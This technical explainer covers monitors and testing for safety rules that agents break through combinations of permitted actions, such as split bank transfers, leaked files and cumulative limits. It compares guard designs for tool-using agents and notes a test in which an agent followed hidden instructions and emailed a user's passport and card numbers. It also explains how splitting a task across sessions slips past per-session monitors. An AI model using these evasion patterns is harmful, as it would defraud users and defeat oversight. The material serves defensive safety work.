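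A model that reads the whole trajectory has the information it needs to recognise a split transfer or a leaked file. Whether it recognises them depends on the policy it picks and on what it has learned, and these scores do not separate breaches made up of permitted calls from single forbidden calls. A verdict on a complete trajectory comes too late to block the action that completes the breach, though it can still help if someone can reverse the transfer or revoke access to the file. Running the model on the unfinished trajectory before each call would allow blocking, but it would delay every call while the model reads and use the model on input unlike its training data.

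### Two breaches under the four designs

The table shows how each design, as published, handles an agent posting an internal document externally and an agent making two $1,000 transfers to a known payee.

| Design | What it remembers | Document posted outside | Two transfers of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositor | Highest sensitivity so far, and whether any data must stay inside | Blocks it if the labels are right | Passes both |
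| *ToolGuardian* | Order of calls within a workflow | Blocks it if a rule covers the two types of call | Passes both unless someone adds a rule |
| *NOMOS* | Facts from tool results and user messages, and unused confirmations | Blocks it if the user did not name the destination | Passes both under its banking rules |
| *RePolicy* | The whole trajectory | May flag it afterwards | May flag them afterwards if a policy bans splitting |

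The Compositor allows the two transfers because it has no entry for amounts and always permits calls that fall under the same policy. *ToolGuardian* would need only a rule to catch them, since Answer Set Programming can add up numbers. *NOMOS* does not track whether content is confidential. In one travel test, the agent followed hidden instructions and emailed the user's passport and card numbers, and its gate allowed the email because the user had named the address.

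A deployer worried about both breaches could combine the Compositor's record of sensitivity, the single-use confirmations of *NOMOS* and a running total of payments. These are small deterministic checks, so they should add little delay, and *RePolicy* could review the finished sessions. Nobody has published a test of this combination, and each check would add its own refusals, so the deployer should measure how much work is lost to them before relying on it.

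### Tasks split across sessions or agents

A monitor that keeps a separate record for each session, and discards it when the session ends, can miss a breach that spans several sessions. Suppose a bank allows $1,000 per payee per day and three agents each send $1,000 to the same payee in separate sessions on the same day. Each monitor records $1,000 and reports no breach, although the payee has received $3,000. Similarly, *RePolicy* evaluates one trajectory at a time, so if a task is spread over two trajectories, it evaluates each part separately. The published tests of the Compositor, *ToolGuardian* and *NOMOS* do not cover tasks split in this way.

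To enforce limits on totals, the bank's transfer service should keep the record, because it processes every payment, whichever agent or session it comes from, and can add them up by payee. The service has to check the total and add the new payment in a single step. Otherwise two sessions can both read a total of $0 at the same moment and both send $1,000. As with the trips of a vehicle fleet, the total should be tied to whatever the limit protects, here the account, because a deployer can start new agents at any time.

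When a rule forbids outside calls after an agent reads restricted data, the sensitivity label should stay with the data as it moves between sessions and agents. Suppose one session reads salaries and saves a summary, and a later session opens the summary to post it. If the file system gave the summary the same label as the salaries, opening it would raise the later session's sensitivity level and block the post. Messages between agents need labels for the same reason. If all of a company's agents shared one record of sensitivity instead, the first agent to open a restricted file would block outside calls for every other agent.

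The Compositor already looks up a label for each file when an agent opens it, and its four steps can start from the sensitivity of the input data instead of from "public". Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues suggest dividing long workflows into shorter chains, each with its own joint policy, to recover some of the lost work. If every chain started from "public", splitting a workflow between reading a file and posting it would erase the record of the file's sensitivity. Each chain should therefore start from the level at which the previous one ended and keep any ban on sending data outside.

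## Testing whether the rule holds

A reviewer can use the same procedure to judge an agent that drives a vehicle or one that calls tools. The reviewer labels complete runs, searches for breaches, works out what the clean runs prove, measures the monitor's errors and presents the evidence in a written safety argument.

### Labelling whole runs

Testers have to label the whole run, because counting forbidden actions can't reveal a cumulative-action failure. For the vehicle, a tester marks d v b as a breach and d v n as acceptable, without marking any single command. The labels should come from people who know the prohibition or from a checker written independently of the monitor, because labels taken from the monitor would repeat its mistakes.

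Prashant and Easwaran, who gave the earlier example of a limit on average speed, use labels on trajectories to estimate how often a trained agent breaks a rule.

1. They run the agent N times and count the runs that violate the rule.
2. A neural network compresses each state the agent visited into a few numbers.
3. A program fits two boundaries in this compressed space, a strict one around the states it can confidently count as safe and a looser one around those that may be safe. It also calculates a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate.
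4. The agent trains again from starting states that tend to lead into the zone between the boundaries, and the program recalculates the bounds.

With 1,000 runs and a confidence level of 99.9%, the bounds on how often a simulated walking robot breaks its rule narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18%. For a cart balancing a pole, they narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15%. With ordinary training in place of step 4, the bounds were 20–45% for the robot and 21–43% for the cart. The paper calls its guarantees "probably approximately safe", but they describe a measured risk, and a robot that breaks its rule in at least 9% of runs is not safe in the everyday sense.

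The method assumes that every starting state is safe, that the strict region lies inside the looser one, and that the test runs resemble those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call the last assumption trivial, though it is often the hardest to meet. Their experiments define violations by a set of unsafe states, so they don't test the average-speed rule. The boundaries classify individual states, so the vehicle's state would again have to include the flags.

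### Searching for breaches

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare combinations. Suppose the vehicle accepts 20 commands, each run consists of three chosen at random, and a breach requires d, v and b in any order. Then 6 of the 8,000 possible sequences are breaches, or about one in 1,333. A tester has a 47% chance of seeing no breach in 1,000 runs, and needs about 4,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If a breach required four particular commands in a run of four, only about one run in 6,667 would be a breach.

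A directed search measures how close each run came to a breach and uses this to choose the next run. *Falsification* does this for rules written in temporal logic. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that a program scores how strongly a run satisfies the rule, then changes the inputs to lower the score. The score turns negative when the run breaks the rule.

For the vehicle, the score can be the number of flags still off. Suppose a tester can save the simulator's state, try a random command, and restore that state unless the command turns on another flag. The first flag takes about 7 tries on average, the second 10 and the third 20, so this search reaches a breach after about 37 commands, compared with about 4,000 for random three-command runs.

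That search tests the monitor, because the tester picks the commands. To test a learned policy, the tester has to let the agent pick the commands and instead vary the starting conditions or outside events. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one such method, adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning agent chooses disturbances and earns reward for finding the most probable route to a failure. An earlier team used it to test a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. For the vehicle, the disturbances could be braking faults and people stepping into the road.

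*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the log of an agent's training. The model simulates a run from a given starting condition and estimates the chance of failure, so the tester uses real simulator runs only on cases that seem likely to fail. In 50 such runs, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 for a humanoid robot and 12.2 for a self-driving car. Random testing found fewer than one in the parking and driving tasks and at most four for the humanoid. These failures were crashes, falls and similar events visible in a single state. To find breaches of a sequence rule, the model would need trajectory labels and a log that contains some breaches.

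Xu and colleagues also identified two ways such tests can mislead. When they reran logged cases with the finished agent, between 2% and 10% of the verdicts changed, partly because the agent had kept learning after the cases were logged. Searches that start from known failures can also keep returning those same failures. One search in the driving task averaged 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33 of these were exact repeats.

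A directed search can do worse than random testing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested four agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Their own method spreads tests evenly but first tries the starting conditions that people consider hardest. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

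| Task | Random | Their method | Four other directed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 658 to 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 567 to 836 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2,177 | 444 | 96 to over 96,000 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 to 4,008 |

Lin and colleagues point out that many existing methods search for low rewards, which give little guidance when an agent nearly always succeeds. In the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward. Reward is even less useful for finding violations of a sequence rule that it doesn't include, so the search should use the monitor's flags or totals.

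If the model is small enough, a program can check every combination of state and command. The vehicle's flags have seven allowed states and there are seven commands, so the program can check all 49 combinations and confirm that the monitor blocks exactly the three that lead to 111. To check a learned policy, reviewers first need a simplified model. In an example from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, they estimate the model's transition probabilities from 5,000 runs, and a program called PRISM then calculates the chance of each outcome. An event that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 61% chance of being absent from those 5,000, and the model would then give it a probability of zero.

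People can also try to break the rule themselves, which is known as red-teaming. They may notice a command that the rule's author overlooked, or a harmful plan that satisfies the rule as written. A program that searches only for breaches of the written rule can't find such a plan.

| Method | What it does best | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs under realistic conditions | Estimates how often breaches occur | An upper bound on the breach rate |
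| Directed search | Finds breaches with few runs | No bound, because the search did not sample runs as deployment would |
| Exhaustive check of a model | Covers every sequence in the model | That the model contains no breach |
| Human red-teaming | Finds gaps in the rule itself | Only that these people found nothing in the time they had |

### What a clean result means

A tester who sees no breach in 3,000 independent runs can state with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most about 0.1%. If each run has a chance p of a breach, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which for 3,000 runs falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The bound is roughly 3/N, so a claim of at most one breach in 10,000 runs needs 30,000 clean runs. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day would have about one breach a day.

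The bound assumes independent runs. If the agent and its simulator are deterministic, 3,000 repeats from one starting point are a single test. If the runs consist of 100 nearly identical runs on each of 30 maps, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, which would put the bound at about 10%. Retraining the agent also restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different learned policy.

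Prashant and Easwaran offer a shortcut formula that also allows for the number of parameters in a fitted boundary. With k violations in N runs and |φ| parameters, let m = k + |φ| − 1. At a confidence level of 1 − δ, the bound is then:

(m + √(2m ln(1/δ))) / N

This formula is too optimistic when breaches are rare. For two parameters, 1,000 clean runs and 99.9% confidence, it gives a bound of 0.47%, but the theorem it comes from gives about 0.92%. With one parameter, the formula gives a bound of zero, which no finite number of tests can justify. A reviewer should solve the theorem's inequality directly.

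A run can also be clean because the rule never applied. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) therefore reports "nonvacuous" compliance, which covers only the encounters where a rule applied. If only 60 of the vehicle's 3,000 clean runs ever had two flags on, the overall breach rate is still at most 0.1% under the test conditions, but the bound for runs that reach a two-flag state is about 5%. The 5% bound is the relevant one if the vehicle enters such states more often in deployment.

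The length of a run also matters, since ten-minute tests provide little evidence about whether an agent will stay within a daily limit. The tester should also report results with the monitor on and off, since the agent may rely on the monitor to correct it. A careful claim might read: "In 3,000 independent runs of up to 500 commands, on maps drawn at random from the deployment area and with the monitor on, the agent never broke the rule. The breach rate under these conditions is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence."

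### Measuring the monitor

When breaches are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a breach, and the monitor detects 90% of breaches but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless runs. Over 10,000 runs, it will raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless runs.

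A monitor that computes a correctly written rule from accurate inputs raises no false alarms. False alarms arise when sensors are wrong, when the rule is stricter than the prohibition, or when the monitor predicts breaches instead of detecting them. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of checks on tool-using agents, cites a test in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless ones. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were a breach, only about one alarm in 2,900 would be real, even if the monitors caught every breach.

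Because breaches are rare, the tester needs one set of runs with known breaches to measure detection and another of ordinary runs to measure false alarms. The known breaches can come from directed search or red-teaming. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 known breaches, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 78% to 97%, provided the 50 are typical of the breaches it will face. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors for a self-driving model, gives only the number of alarms for a test set with no safe cases. It also compares each monitor's delay with the driving model's rate of ten plans a second, since an alarm that arrives too late can't stop the plan.

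Some monitors are designed to predict a breach early enough for a slow fallback to work. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses only the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action. The monitor groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups the run has visited. A random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on labelled runs, then estimates the chance of a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval reaches 50%. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three tasks.

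| Task | Violations caught | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

In the pole task, where nearly 10% of the runs were unsafe, 90% of the alarms were real. If only one run in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. Waiting until the lower end of the interval passed 50% removed all 11 false alarms in the pole task, but it delayed the average warning from step 41 to step 57.

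The monitor's record ignores the order of visits, so it cannot distinguish two runs that passed through the same groups in different orders. The record also depends on what the agent has learned, so it will not show whether the braking is suspended if the agent's Q-values are the same either way.

Later systems calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov model of an agent's behaviour and uses PRISM to calculate this chance from the model. In tests on a household-style embodied agent, the agent broke a rule in 40.63% of runs without a monitor and completed 59.38% of its tasks. A strict alarm threshold cut completion to 10.42%, while a middle setting kept it at 41.14% and reduced violations to nearly half the original rate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calculates such probabilities in advance for each category of task, so looking one up takes under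 0.001 milliseconds. Its threshold also trades missed violations against false alarms, and deployers should set it using the violation rate they expect.

### The written safety argument

A safety argument links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) outlined one for agents that keep learning after deployment. The claim that the system is acceptably safe depends on four others: that it is in a safe configuration, can change its behaviour safely, can move safely to a fail-safe state, and is safe once there. They left the evidence for each claim to later work. They also asked whether anyone can list the permissible actions in advance without excluding the safest one. Such a list would not be enough to enforce a sequence rule, because permitted actions can break the rule in combination.

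*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* proposes AMLAS-RL, a method for collecting evidence in six stages. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo.

**Stage 1, safety scoping,** describes the system and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps. The last requirement is a sequence rule, since no single step in a zone breaks it on its own. Decisions about what a prohibition covers belong in this stage.

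**Stage 2, safety requirements,** translates these into terms an engineer can implement. The paper notes that judging single pairs of states and actions is hard in reinforcement learning and recommends analysing sequences. The 20-step limit carries over unchanged, but its wording is ambiguous. The hazard analysis refers to cumulative time, while the requirement could also mean a single stay. A vehicle that spent 19 steps in each of three zones would total 57 steps, which breaks a cumulative limit but not a limit on each stay. Writing the requirement as a formula or automaton would settle which reading applies.

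**Stage 3, data management,** produces a training plan, a test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that an independent team keeps hidden from the developers. For a sequence rule, the test and verification plans should both name the statistic that will determine whether the rule holds, which here is the share of missions with more than 20 steps in the zones.

In **Stage 4, model learning**, the developers trained and tested the agent. In 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.2% of missions, collided in 7.56% and spent an average of 15.94 steps in the zones. The developers concluded that the agent met the requirements, but here too an average can't show that each mission stayed within the limit. The success rate also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%.

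In **stage 5, verification,** the independent team got similar results in 500 random trials. But in 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.48 steps. The vehicle therefore failed two requirements, and the paper advises returning to stage 3.

The PRISM model gave an average of 17.52 steps in the zones. Its states don't record how many steps the vehicle has spent there, so it can't be used to calculate the share of missions that exceed 20. Adding a counter with 22 values, for 0 to 20 and "more than 20", would fix this. The printed formulas also swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team checked what it intended. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by trying each formula on a few runs where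 the correct result is known.

**Stage 6, deployment,** tests the agent inside the complete system and keeps a log of faulty behaviour. The paper recommends logging sequences of states, but its example uses the log to find the state and action that immediately led to a fault. For the 20-step limit, that would identify only the 21st step, so investigators also need the record of the previous 20.

### Symptoms and likely causes

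When a test or a deployed agent gives a puzzling result, the pattern often suggests where to look.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The log marks every action as passed, but the outcome is forbidden | The check judges actions singly, or the rule omits this combination | Replay the run through a monitor that keeps the full history |
| People label a run as a breach, but the monitor stays silent | The monitor missed an event, or the rule differs from the prohibition | Compare the monitor's flags with the measured state at each step |
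| Thousands of random runs are clean, but a directed search soon finds a breach | The random runs rarely came close to one | Count visits to states one action away from a breach |
| Average cost is within the limit, but some runs cause damage | The evidence gives an average for a rule about every run | Report the share of runs over the limit |
| An exhaustive check passes, but the simulator produces a breach | The model lacks an event or a running count | Find the first step that the model treats as impossible |
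| A recorded failure passes on a rerun | The record comes from an earlier version of the agent, or chance affects the outcome | Rerun it several times with the final agent |
| Tests are clean, but breaches follow deployment | Real runs are longer, start differently or share a total with other agents | Repeat the tests under logged deployment conditions |
| Operators dismiss alarms without reading them | Breaches are so rare that nearly all alarms are false | Recalculate the share of real alarms at the deployed breach rate |
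| The monitor warns before each breach, but the fallback finishes too late | The alarm threshold is too high for the fallback's speed | Compare the warning time with the time the fallback takes |
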